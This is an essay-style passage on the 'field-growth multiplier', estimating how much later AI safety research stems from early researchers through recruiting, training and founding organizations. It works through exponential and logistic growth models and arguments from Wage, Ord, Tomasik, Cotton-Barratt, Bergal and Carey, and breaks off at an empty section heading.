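# Field-growth multipliers and the value of early AI safety researchers

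## What the multiplier measures and why it matters

The field-growth multiplier is an estimate of how much later work in a research field happened because of one person's earlier work in it. People use the idea mostly in arguments about AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In the early 2010s a few small institutes worked on this. By 2025 about 1,100 people worked on it full time, according to McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Some of the early members recruited, taught, hired or funded the later ones, so a fair account of what an early member achieved has to include some of the later members' work, though it is hard to say how much.

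Someone judging today whether it was worth bringing five people into AI safety in 2012 could list the downsides fairly easily: five salaries, the other work those people would have done, and, if some critics are right, faster AI development. The size of the benefits depends almost entirely on what is counted. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, only began its rapid rise around 2012, so none of the five could have studied anything like a modern chatbot then. The money may look poorly spent if only their papers count, but it looks like a bargain if each of them is credited with ten later researchers.

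GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose grantmaking arm later became Coefficient Giving, now the largest funder of AI safety work, took a first look at the cause in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The staff worried that the biggest risks were probably still decades off, and that other people might do the most important work once the danger was close, making early efforts redundant or inefficient. But they also thought that building and shaping the field could have consequences decades later, even if the early research itself did not. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was less hesitant. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), he called the field "tiny but burgeoning" and argued for pushing on it right away, both to start making progress and to recruit top minds who would already be in place when the problem became clearer.

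### AI safety around 2012

Authors define AI safety research differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers only technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It sorts this work into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, monitoring and controlling those systems in use, and preparing society for failures. It excludes policy research, which counts of the field usually include, as do the definitions below.

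Very little of this existed in 2012. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. McAleese's tables of safety organizations contain only three other entries dated 2012 or earlier: the AI company DeepMind, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

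Even five entries overstate the size of the field. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that DeepMind, founded in 2010, had only three or four full-time technical safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of them recent arrivals. The Cambridge centre was still so new in 2015 that GiveWell could not report a budget for it. AI Impacts found that FHI and MIRI did almost all of the work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows as late as the end of 2016.

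The intuition behind the multiplier comes from the field's small size. Adding one researcher makes a field of ten 10% larger, but a field of 1,100 less than 0.1% larger.

### Direct work, capacity-building and the counterfactual

Direct work is research or policy work on the problem itself. Capacity-building, often called field-building, is recruiting, training, connecting or funding people so that more of them do direct work later.

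The usual argument for capacity-building starts with two friends, and Bergal (2026) gives a version of it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Suppose a researcher with twenty years of work ahead spends one month persuading an equally able friend to enter the field for twenty years too. The researcher gives up one month of direct work, and the friend adds 240. Together they do 479 months of research, almost double the 240 the researcher would have done alone.

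That sum assumes the friend would never have joined otherwise. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the person or programme being evaluated, and only the difference from it counts. If the friend would have joined a year later anyway, the month of persuasion added 12 months of work, which raises the researcher's total effect by about 5 percent. The gain is smaller still if the friend takes a job that another good applicant would have filled, though *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often large.

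The same guide applies this reasoning to a whole organization. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety with a team of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those people around 10 percent more likely to join, 80,000 Hours reasons, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The number of people with jobs is a count, but the 10 percent is an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it. At 2 percent, BlueDot would get credit for about 20 careers, which may still be a good return for a team of seven.

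A lot of money and many career decisions rest on arguments of this kind. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025. She thinks many of the people the larger safety organizations are now hiring for research and policy jobs could found capacity-building organizations and would do more good that way. She acknowledges that this is true only if the direct work they give up is not too valuable and it is feasible to bring in others as talented as they are. She focuses on feasibility and concedes that she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with capacity building.

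### How one researcher leads to others

Direct work and capacity-building overlap in practice, because someone who only does research can still enlarge the field through four main channels.

Recruiting is the most obvious of them, and it often happens in person. Bergal describes Adam Kaufman, who believed that superintelligent AI would be frightening but assumed he would not live to see it. At Harvard he joined a student reading group on AI safety. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research nonprofit Redwood Research, and he now works there. Kaufman thinks that without the student group he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

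Training gives interested people the skills to contribute. MATS, a programme that places newcomers with established researchers, is the best-known example in AI safety, and its own staff are former participants. Ryan Kidd, who was mentored there by the researcher John Wentworth, sent the organizers a document on how to improve the programme and has helped lead it since late 2022. Universities also train researchers, but more slowly. As 80,000 Hours notes, an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students, though one who cares little for mentoring will not develop much talent.

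People also need somewhere to work, so founding organizations counts as its own channel. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that applications from would-be mentors at MATS grow by a factor of 1.5 a year and applications from trainees grow faster, while the number of researchers deployed grows by a factor of only 1.25. At that rate, the number of working researchers would rise about sixfold in eight years, well short of the ten- to hundredfold increase he considers as a goal. Kidd concludes that a shortage of founders and training programmes is the main constraint. He runs a training programme and declares the conflict of interest. A shortage of research ideas worth staffing would also fit his figures, though he discusses and rejects that explanation.

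The last channel is work that makes the field credible or attractive to people its author never meets. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, were formative in their decision to join. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had a wider reach. Burden et al. (2023) write in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the book and the rise of deep learning together "served as a rallying cry for research talent and funding". The book's effect can't be separated from that of deep learning. Elsewhere, Burden et al. write only that the book's publicity "may have contributed".

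Real careers draw on several channels. In 2015, during Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, someone handed him *Superintelligence*. Years later, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for his first safety research. He then trained at MATS, where his mentor Evan Hubinger encouraged him to start an organization. In 2023 he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and McAleese lists it with 19 staff. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and he also called the grant "super important".

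If he is right that each of these was necessary, then Bostrom, the fund, MATS and Hubinger could each truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without them. Each could fairly claim all 19 staff, but adding the four claims would give 76, counting every person four times. This mistake is easy to make when every programme reports its own impact. Bergal chose these stories herself and says they are to some extent cherry-picked, so they are good evidence that the channels exist but poor evidence of how often they work.

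The channels may also depend on each other over time. In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Acelas (2025) describes three stages. Until 2016, a few writers made the case for the field and pointed to things worth doing. From about 2016 to 2021, those writers and their keenest supporters started organizations and learned to run programmes, though much of their research then may have had little direct effect. When AI drew wide attention from 2022, the community could already turn newcomers into researchers. Acelas calls this story simplified, but if it is roughly right, much of an early member's multiplier took a decade to appear and depended on a surge of public interest that the early members did not control.

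### Headcount, researcher-years and value

A researcher-year is one person working full time on AI safety for one year. The field-growth multiplier is the number of extra researcher-years done by a given date because of one extra researcher-year done earlier, counting that year itself. Written out, with *T* as the closing date:

*M* = (researcher-years done by *T* with the extra early year) − (researcher-years done by *T* without it)

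A multiplier of 1 means that the early year of work led to no further work. The multiplier can fall below 1 because a clumsy advocate can put people off, and 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage. It also depends heavily on the closing date. For AI safety, the natural choice is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, because safety work done after that may come too late.

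People often confuse this quantity with two others, the extra headcount at the end and the extra value. A small example shows how headcount differs from researcher-years. One person works on AI safety only in 2012. The table gives four things that might follow by the end of 2025.

| What follows from the extra year in 2012 | Extra headcount at the end of 2025 | Extra researcher-years by then (the multiplier) |
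|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| A recruit who would never have joined works from 2016 onwards | 1 | 11 |
| A recruit who would have joined in 2020 starts in 2016 instead | 0 | 5 |
| A recruit who would never have joined starts at the beginning of 2025 | 1 | 2 |

The recruit who merely started four years sooner does not change the 2025 headcount, yet the early year still has a multiplier of 5. The recruit who arrived in 2025 adds as much to the headcount as the one who arrived in 2016, but less than a fifth as much to the total work done. The claim that the field is now some percentage larger because of an early member is about headcount. Getting a multiplier from it requires adding up the effect over all the years in between.

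Value is harder to measure, because researcher-years are not interchangeable. The value of a researcher-year depends on who does the work, on what topic, when, and how many others are already working on it. If GiveWell's worry was right and the early research proved redundant, the 2012 year in the table might be worth almost nothing by itself, and nearly all the value would lie in the years that followed. Some models account for these differences by weighting researcher-years. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, based its 2023 models on the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a researcher-year weighted by role, ability and relevance of topic.

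How a multiplier weights recruits can matter more than how many it counts. Under Kidd's article, one commenter objected that multiplier effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate, because recruits tend to drift from the right problem to an easier, useless one, and said this had happened at MATS. Another claimed that the median MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had dropped from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding scores had gone up. The critic answered that such measures mostly track skill at machine learning, which the critic did not think the field lacked. Nobody in the exchange disputed that MATS had brought people in. They disagreed about whether a good machine-learning engineer with little interest in AI strategy is worth having, and the value of a large part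 of the field's recent growth depends on the answer.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of the field's growth. AI Impacts points out that a researcher who moves from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI may then cost about ten times as much. Several key people made such moves in the mid-2010s, so measured spending rose faster than the amount of research.

This leaves two questions about the five people of 2012. One is how large their multiplier is in a model with defensible assumptions about how fields grow and when they stop growing. The other is whether the multiplier was realized, meaning that particular people entered the field earlier, or at all, because of the five. A good answer to the first question does not settle the second. Growth after 2022 would look much the same on a chart whether early members had helped prepare the field for it or the sudden fame of chatbots had caused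 nearly all of it. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to that fame and doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate field-building, but it did some of that field-building itself.

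## The argument from exponential growth

The best-known argument for acting early in a growing movement began as career advice in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. In *The haste consideration*, a post on the 80,000 Hours blog, Matt Wage (2012) claimed that resources for improving the world are "vastly more valuable if you have those resources sooner", and gave another person as an example of such a resource.

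### Wage's one-step argument

Wage asks how long someone working full time would need to convince one other person who is at least as good at improving the world. He thinks most people could do it in under two years. He then compares two paths for a graduate. In one, she does nothing altruistic for two years, then does as much good as she can for the rest of her life. In the other, she spends those two years convincing one person, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, and then stops for good. The second path does at least as much good, because her recruit does at least as much as she would have done.

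Wage concludes that the next two years of a person's life could plausibly be worth more than all the rest. He advises people choosing a career to pay special attention to what they would be doing in the next few years, since several years of study in which they do nothing altruistic are a major drawback.

Some readers objected that the graduate who starts late might go on to convince ten people. Wage replies that the recruit is, by assumption, at least as good as she is, and so would do something at least as valuable. The logic holds, but it depends on her finding such a recruit. People who could bring in ten excellent people are rare, and one who doesn't already have altruistic plans is probably much harder to find in two years than one more enthusiast.

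The argument also has only one step, in which one person finds one replacement who need not recruit anybody. This step alone can't produce a large multiplier. If the graduate has 40 working years, spends two of them recruiting and then goes back to work, she and her recruit do 78 years of work between them instead of 40, slightly less than double.

If everyone recruits one person like themselves every two years, one person becomes 32 after ten years and 1,024 after twenty. Brian Tomasik treats this growth as a rate of return, like interest on savings, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*. If it takes *N* years to create another person like oneself, the annual return *r* satisfies (1 + *r*)^*N* = 2. Wage's figure of two years gives an annual return of about 41 percent.

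Tomasik doubts that such returns last, mainly because growth levels off. He imagines activists in 1975 whose movement was growing by 50 percent a year. By the same reasoning, a year of their work would have been 58 times as important as a year of work in 1985, and about 190,000 times as important as one in 2005. He allows that someone like Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped found the modern animal-rights movement, might have had an effect on that scale, but he presumes the movement would have emerged without Singer, perhaps a few years later or slightly smaller.

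### From a growth rate to a multiplier

A simple model shows how much compounding adds while it lasts. Suppose one extra person joins a field, stays, and brings in *r* new people a year. Each recruit starts work at once, also stays, and recruits at the same rate. The number of extra people, *N*, then grows in proportion to itself:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*, starting from *N* = 1

After *T* years the number of extra people is e^(*rT*). The work they have done is the sum of that number over the whole period:

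extra researcher-years = (e^(*rT*) − 1) / *r*

With *r* = 0.24 and *T* = 10, a group that starts with one person doubles in just under three years and has e^2.4, or about 11, people after ten. By then they have done about 42 researcher-years of work, compared with the 10 that the original person would have done alone, so compounding multiplies the total by 4.2. The doubling time is roughly what *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found for technical AI safety staff, who numbered about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Over the longer run, it found that technical staff grew by 21 percent a year, which is slower than the 27 percent implied by a continuous rate of 0.24.

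The factor of 4.2 is much smaller than the headcount of 11 because about half of the recruits arrive in the last three years. Dividing the size of today's field by its size ten years ago therefore overstates an early member's multiplier, even if early members caused all the growth.

The factor depends only on *rT*, the growth rate times the length of the period, and it rises steeply with both.

| Recruits per person per year (*r*) | Growth per year | Factor over 5 years | Factor over 10 years | Factor over 20 years |
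|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.24 | 27% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 0.347 (Wage's doubling every two years) | 41% | 2.7 | 8.9 | 148 |

These factors are averages over a person's whole stay, and the individual years differ a lot. At *r* = 0.24 over ten years, the first year of work has a multiplier of 9.8, because anyone recruited then has nine years to work and recruit others. The tenth year has a multiplier of 1.1. The five people of 2012 should therefore get a multiplier of about 10 if the question is about their first year, and about 4 if it is about their first decade.

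The model also shows that Wage's conclusion depends on the growth rate. If the group doubles every two years, the first two years of a ten-year stay account for 16/31 of the total value, just over half, as Wage claims. At *r* = 0.24 they are still the most valuable two years, but they account for only 42 percent.

Small changes to the assumptions can greatly change the total. If recruits need a year of training before they can work and recruit, the 42 researcher-years fall to 26. If recruits start at once but a tenth of the group leaves every year, the total falls to 22. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note on planning for early and late AI, handles departures the same way. It puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year and suggests subtracting something for the risk that the movement fizzles out, drifts in its values or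 loses its resources.

Estimating *r* is harder than making either of these corrections. A field can grow by 24 percent a year because its members recruit or because news coverage of AI attracts people, and only the growth caused by members belongs in the formula. If members cause half of the growth, *r* is 0.12 and the ten-year factor drops from 4.2 to 1.9.

### Ord on when work is worth most

Growth is one of several reasons why it matters when work is done. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord identified five in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, and Ord had mainly AI in mind.

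Ord calls one reason for waiting nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may learn that AI was the wrong risk, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. GiveWell had a similar worry a year later but didn't put a number on it.

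The other four effects favour starting early. Course setting means finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction, such as training specialists when it needs generalists. Correcting the direction helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, like a degree, which is useful for longer if earned at the start of a career. Organizations can also improve themselves, especially by making their own collapse less likely. Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Serial depth is the need to do some things in order, as builders must finish one storey before they start the next. Ord was least sure about this last effect, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

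Ord gave his most striking estimate for growth, writing that an extra hour of movement building early on "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. He did not show a calculation, but he cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years for growth. An hour that compounds at 20 percent a year becomes 95 hours after 25 years, and at 14 percent it becomes 98 hours after 35 years. Both rates fit the "double digit percentage growth" he expected a young movement to manage.

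The arithmetic behind a hundredfold return was therefore reasonable, but it required decades of unbroken growth. Ord expected growth to plateau once the people who were easiest to reach had joined. He instead values growth as a one-off improvement. An organization that goes from raising $10,000 a year to raising $1 million a year has made a valuable and lasting gain, but that gain no longer compounds.

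He also saw reasons to hold back, because a movement that grows quickly may lower the quality of its discussions, change its core values or become more likely to collapse. The EA Forum's *Value of movement growth*, a topic page on effective altruism's main discussion site, describes how those values might change as many people arrive with one particular interest and slowly reorient the whole movement around it.

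### Whether recruits stay flexible

From these combined effects, Ord concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and leave most research on specific risks for later. Money, influence and committed supporters hold their value better than specific research because a movement can redirect them once it understands the risks better.

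People are harder to redirect than money, though. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a forum post published nine years after Wage's article, argues that recruits' habits and attitudes harden. When leaders of the effective altruism movement changed their priorities, members complained that the new message did not represent them.

A commenter replied with an example. In 2015 someone spends a year recruiting and gains two years of other people's effort. By 2020 the recruiter believes that a different cause is ten times as important, but only a quarter of the recruits are willing to switch. The six months of effort they contribute are worth five years of work on the old cause, so the year of recruiting did five times as much good as a year of direct work on that cause. In this example, recruiting does more good than direct work as long as more than 5 percent of the recruits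 switch.

The post's author accepted that the point did not count against Wage's argument, but still thought recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty, partly because persuading others hardens recruiters' own views and leaves them less time to think. The example also assumes that the recruiter's new view is correct. In AI safety, the disagreement matters most for people who joined before modern chatbots, because the systems they prepared to study were quite different from the ones that arrived.

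### Ord's advice twelve years later

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the EA Forum, featured Ord's article again and attached a poll. It asked whether the effective altruism movement should have put more into growing its community over the previous ten years, even if that had meant less research. Three people commented on their answers. One leaned towards yes but was wary of second-guessing a marked success. This commenter said the movement still seemed to lack the talent and power needed for big problems, and seemed to have drained resources several times from projects that were growing well. Another thought more investment might have been worthwhile if it had followed the example of the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. The third answered mostly from a belief that people who expect powerful AI soon have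 too much weight in the discussion. Three comments can't show what the movement thinks, and the question covered the whole movement, which has causes other than AI.

Ord still believes in compounding. His *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives the example of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord estimates that the members have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. This estimate credits the founders with every member. Pledging some income is also a much smaller step than changing careers, so a research field would probably grow more slowly.

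His median date for transformative AI is now 2038, 24 years after his original article, so by his estimate the window has barely changed. A hundredfold return over 24 years requires growth of 21 percent a year. For someone who expects transformative AI in 2028, the window is only 14 years and the required rate is 39 percent.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. In an interview with Robert Wiblin later in 2026, he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results soon. But he is now much more favorable toward early direct work than he was in 2014. *Broad Timelines* argues that safety research and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work on them more valuable.

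### Why recruiting needs direct work

A movement whose members only recruit never does the work it exists to do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who built a model of how movements grow, calls it obvious that movement building cannot always be better than direct work. Some readers suspect that the whole idea is a pyramid scheme.

Ord answered the pyramid-scheme charge in comments under Wage's post, which Tomasik reproduces. In a pyramid scheme, people profit from those below them, and most participants lose because the population runs out. Here nobody collects anything from their recruits. Ord compares the situation to Google, whose founders would have been foolish to spend all their time coding when they could also hire programmers, and then hire people to do the hiring.

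But he agreed that a group whose members only recruit other recruiters would not see much lasting growth, even if it promised to start the real work later. He thought an organization would attract far more people if it spent a large part of its time, "maybe half?", on the work itself. If the 11 people in the worked example spend half their time on direct work, they do 21 researcher-years of it instead of 42. One person who never recruits does 10, so the factor falls from 4.2 to 2.1.

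Early research can also help recruitment in other ways. In his 2014 article, Ord suggested that it might earn the academic credibility needed to draw in mainstream researchers, and that a movement that stays abstract for long would be extremely difficult to maintain. He valued early research mainly for these side effects. One commenter on the article thought direct work also determines who joins, because interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it.

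Tomasik favors doing some direct work because people learn from it. His estimates of how much good different projects do have changed by factors of up to 100, and some projects he thought helpful came to look harmful. He considers direct activism one of the best ways to learn how much good a project does. A movement that postponed all its direct work would be recruiting people for untested plans. He also thinks direct activism lowers the risk of burnout.

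*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021) analyses how a movement with a long planning horizon should divide its money and labour. If movement building has diminishing returns, then under the best plan the shares of labour going to direct work and to recruiting each settle at a constant. Total labour also approaches a constant, so even a movement that follows the best plan eventually stops growing.

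### The argument in 2026

The version now in use is closer to Wage's single step than to a compounding model. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal calls the argument behind her example of two friends the naive case for capacity-building. This argument doesn't require the friend who joins to recruit anyone else, but it still depends on two premises, one about the value of the direct work given up and the other about how easy it is to persuade equally able people.

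Bergal cites her team's surveys of people in the field as evidence that deliberate efforts do change careers, against the worry that career choices might be too chaotic for anyone to influence reliably. After joining the organization in 2021, she split her time between technical and capacity-building grants, then moved entirely to capacity building because she thought that team was several times more impactful, maybe ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical work look significantly better than they did then, so she sees more value in the direct work given up.

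Shorter timelines weaken the case for compounding more than the case for recruiting one person. A commenter under her article guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. A reply said that new people often do useful work within a year, some of them while still at university. Both could be right. With two years left and *r* = 0.24, the formula gives a factor of 1.3, so most of an extra person's value is their own work. Persuading an able person to join the field can still be worth a few weeks of a researcher's time if the recruit becomes useful quickly.

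People who run research organizations mostly seem to want both direct work and capacity-building. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that the two complement each other and that researchers should spend more of their time on capacity-building. His colleague Shlegeris found it very unclear whether research at Redwood or training at MATS was the better way to increase the amount of technical safety work. He was more certain that anyone who had a rule of thumb against joining MATS early on was wrong.

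## When the growth stops

The formula for exponential growth assumes that the thousandth recruit is as easy to find as the first. Ord gave a simple counterexample in a comment that Tomasik reproduces. If only four people are interested in an idea, its founder can persuade them early or late but can't recruit a fifth. Another commenter expected recruiting to get harder almost immediately, because the movement's first members came from elite universities and were about as enthusiastic as anyone it would ever attract.

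If a field grows exponentially forever, starting a year earlier makes it larger at every later date by a full year's growth. If growth eventually plateaus, meaning the field levels off at some final size, starting a year earlier only gets the field to that size a year sooner.

### What a head start is worth

Tomasik illustrates this with a series of numbers that represent wealth in his example but fit a movement equally well. The size in successive years is 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then 50 in each of the next fifteen years. Someone who saw only the first five years would think the movement was growing by almost 100 percent a year. Over all 23 years, the sizes add up to 884. If the movement skips its first year and starts at 2, the total over the same number of years rises to 933, a gain of 5.5 percent.

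The head start replaces the movement's smallest year with one more year at 50, so the gain of 49 is the final size minus the starting size. A head start of one doubling time therefore does not double everything that follows.

But 5.5 percent is a share of all the work the movement ever does, and the movement began with a single member. One extra member took it from 1 to 2, and that member gets credit for all 49 extra years of work. Later members get much less. When the movement has 24 members, it takes 12 more to move it forward a year, and they add 26 years of work, or about 2 each. Tomasik concludes that working for a cause next year may not be much worse than working for it now. That is right if a whole movement postpones its work, but a single recruiter who waits loses a lot, because the movement will be bigger and one more person will matter less.

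### One extra member under logistic growth

The logistic curve is the standard model of growth with a ceiling. If *N* is the size of the field, *K* is the plateau and *r* is the growth rate while the field is small, then

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

The bracket is close to 1 at the start and falls to 0 as the field fills up. Starting from *N*₀ members, the size after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) e^(−*rt*))

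The effect of one extra early member is the derivative of *N*(*t*) with respect to *N*₀. Raising *N*₀ shrinks the term *K*/*N*₀ at the rate *K*/*N*₀², so the chain rule gives *K*² e^(−*rt*) divided by *N*₀² and by the square of the denominator above. Since *K* over that denominator is just *N*(*t*), the result simplifies:

extra members at time *t* = (*N*(*t*)/*N*₀)² e^(−*rt*)

While the field is far below its plateau, *N*(*t*)/*N*₀ is about e^(*rt*). Multiplying its square by e^(−*rt*) gives about e^(*rt*), the same result as for exponential growth. Once the field reaches its plateau, *N*(*t*) stops rising and the factor e^(−*rt*) shrinks the effect towards zero.

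Suppose a field starts with 50 people, grows at a rate of 0.3 and levels off at 2,000. Adding up the extra members over time gives the extra researcher-years.

| Years after the start | Field size with plateau | Extra members, with plateau | Extra members, pure exponential | Extra researcher-years so far, with plateau | Extra researcher-years so far, pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 680 | 9.2 | 20 | 43 | 64 |
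| 20 | 1,824 | 3.3 | 403 | 121 | 1,341 |
| 30 | 1,990 | 0.2 | 8,103 | 133 | 27,007 |

The exponential columns soon become unrealistic, since a field of 50 growing at this rate would have about 405,000 members after 30 years. With the plateau, the number of extra members due to the early member peaks at about 10 in year 12, when the field is at half its maximum size, and falls almost to zero by year 30.

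The researcher-years are not lost, because people have already done the work. Their total approaches a limit of *K*/(*rN*₀), or 133, which is more than four times the 30 researcher-years the early member could contribute by working the whole period. Comparing headcounts in year 30 would miss nearly all of these researcher-years.

If the same person had joined a year later, when the field had 67 members, the limit would have been 100 instead of 133, so the first year has a field-growth multiplier of about 34. Joining at the start is worth a third more than joining a year later, the same proportion by which the field grew that year. Wage's preference for acting sooner still holds when growth stops, but the advantage can't exceed the field's plateau size divided by its starting size, which is 40 here.

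The same limit applies to Tomasik's example, in which one year of activism in 1975 seemed to be worth 190,000 years in 2005. For that to be true, a movement with 100 members in 1975 would have needed 19 million by 2005. Tomasik is right to doubt the figure, because it assumes that a movement grows by 50 percent a year for thirty years.

The limit of 133 depends on a plateau that I picked for the example and that would be hard to defend for any real field. With a plateau of 20,000, the limit would be 1,333.

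 Tomasik himself says that nobody knows the length, height or slope of the curve a movement is on.

### Changing the speed or changing the size

Outreach sometimes changes a movement's final size as well as how fast it grows. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a model of when this happens. The model places people on two axes. Awareness is how much a person knows about the movement, and inclination is how much the person favors it, or would on learning more. People who score high on both make up the movement. Publicity, such as a stunt that newspapers cover, raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive opinion piece, reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

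Cotton-Barratt sees four ways for the growth to end. A movement reaches saturation when it has enough people to do the useful work, as a fundraising drive for a single project does. It collapses when people turn against it or lose interest, and his example is Marxism. It ends in controversy when nearly everyone knows about it but only some support it, as with abortion. It reaches acceptance when support becomes normal, as it did for taking lead out of consumer products. He thought effective altruism could not reach saturation because it would hardly run out of useful things to do. One commenter on his EA Forum post replied that a movement can also run out of people it can efficiently reach.

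Under saturation or acceptance the final size is fixed, and outreach only changes how soon the movement gets there. Cotton-Barratt's formula for the gain is

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

His example is a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day, which is worth a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 250 years of work. Each recruit is therefore worth about 25 years of work. That would be 2.5 years if the movement stopped at 20,000 people, or 2,500 years if it reached 10 million.

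The formula gives the same answer as the logistic derivation. The field of 50 initially grows by 14.6 people a year, so one extra member brings its growth forward by 25 days, and 25 days of work by 1,950 people is 133 person-years.

It also gives a rough estimate of the value of one more person joining AI safety now. The field has about 1,100 full-time workers. If it is growing by 24 percent a year, one more person brings its growth forward by a day and a half. In the long run, that adds about 15 researcher-years if the field levels off at 5,000 people, and about 72 if it levels off at 20,000.

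Cotton-Barratt thinks simple counts of recruits can overstate the gain by up to a factor of ten. Signing up people who were about to join anyway uses up likely members without creating new ones. He also assumes that members drive the movement's growth. He writes that if a new technology, political events or a related movement drives it instead, an extra member today could matter much less in the long run. Chatbots are a new technology of this kind, so his warning is directly relevant to AI safety.

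When a movement is controversial, outreach can change its final size, so mistakes do more damage. Suppose a movement of 10,000 is on course for a million, and a stunt would win 300 recruits but permanently put off 1 percent of potential supporters. The movement gains a month of growth and loses 10,000 people at the plateau. Cotton-Barratt estimates that after twenty years at the plateau, the stunt would have destroyed more than twice as much work as it created. Small improvements in opinion can have equally large benefits. In a population of a billion, if the movement appeals to people at least 3.7 standard deviations above average in sympathy instead of 3.8, it grows from 72,000 members to 107,000.

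Tomasik allows for the same possibility. His example is concern for the suffering of wild animals, which he thinks society might never take up unless somebody argues for it.

Cotton-Barratt expected most young movements related to effective altruism to end in controversy or collapse. He also thought a shortage of credible research was holding back interest in existential risk, so the best way to attract people was to do work that showed how they could help. If he was right, some early AI safety papers may have contributed more by attracting people than through their results.

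Jobs and grants probably limit a research field's size at least as much as public opinion does. An early member who raised the plateau in the worked example by 1 percent, from 2,000 to 2,020 researchers, would add 20 researcher-years for every year the field stayed at that size. After seven years, the total would exceed the 133 researcher-years gained by joining early. The people with the largest multipliers may therefore be those who created jobs or grants for others, by founding an organization or persuading a funder, even if they recruited nobody themselves.

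### Carey's retrospective

Ryan Carey, an early member of the effective altruism movement, revisited Wage's argument in 2021 in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*. He wrote that nobody in the movement seemed to believe it any more. His main reason was that the movement's growth had plateaued, falling from more than 50 percent a year around 2010 to about 10 percent a year from 2018 to 2020. He had seen similar patterns in AI safety.

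His second reason was that recruits do not always change their minds when their recruiters do. He accepted that this was no objection to Wage after a reply pointed out that a minority who move to a much better cause can justify the whole effort. The commenter's broader point was that recruiting postpones the question of how to do good, and that this delay is most useful when ideas are improving quickly and least useful to someone who has already worked out what to do.

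Carey's remaining reason was that one person's recruiting becomes less productive over time. Close friends are the easiest to persuade, then other friends, then friends of friends, and recruiting gets harder after university. The people who did the most good because of him were a couple of school friends and some friends from a local group of LessWrong forum readers. His later recruiting made less difference than his direct work. He suggests about a month of full-time recruiting for some students and a year for others.

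This last reason is a bigger problem for the exponential formula than it may seem, because the formula assumes that every member recruits at the same rate forever. Suppose each member persuades half a person, on average, before running out of friends. Those recruits then bring in a quarter of a person, their recruits an eighth, and so on. The whole chain adds up to one extra person, however much time the field has.

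Carey's growth figures are weaker evidence because an apparent plateau can turn out to be a pause. The number of technical AI safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. The field's maximum size evidently depends on how seriously the rest of the world takes AI, and that changed after Carey wrote.

### When people leave

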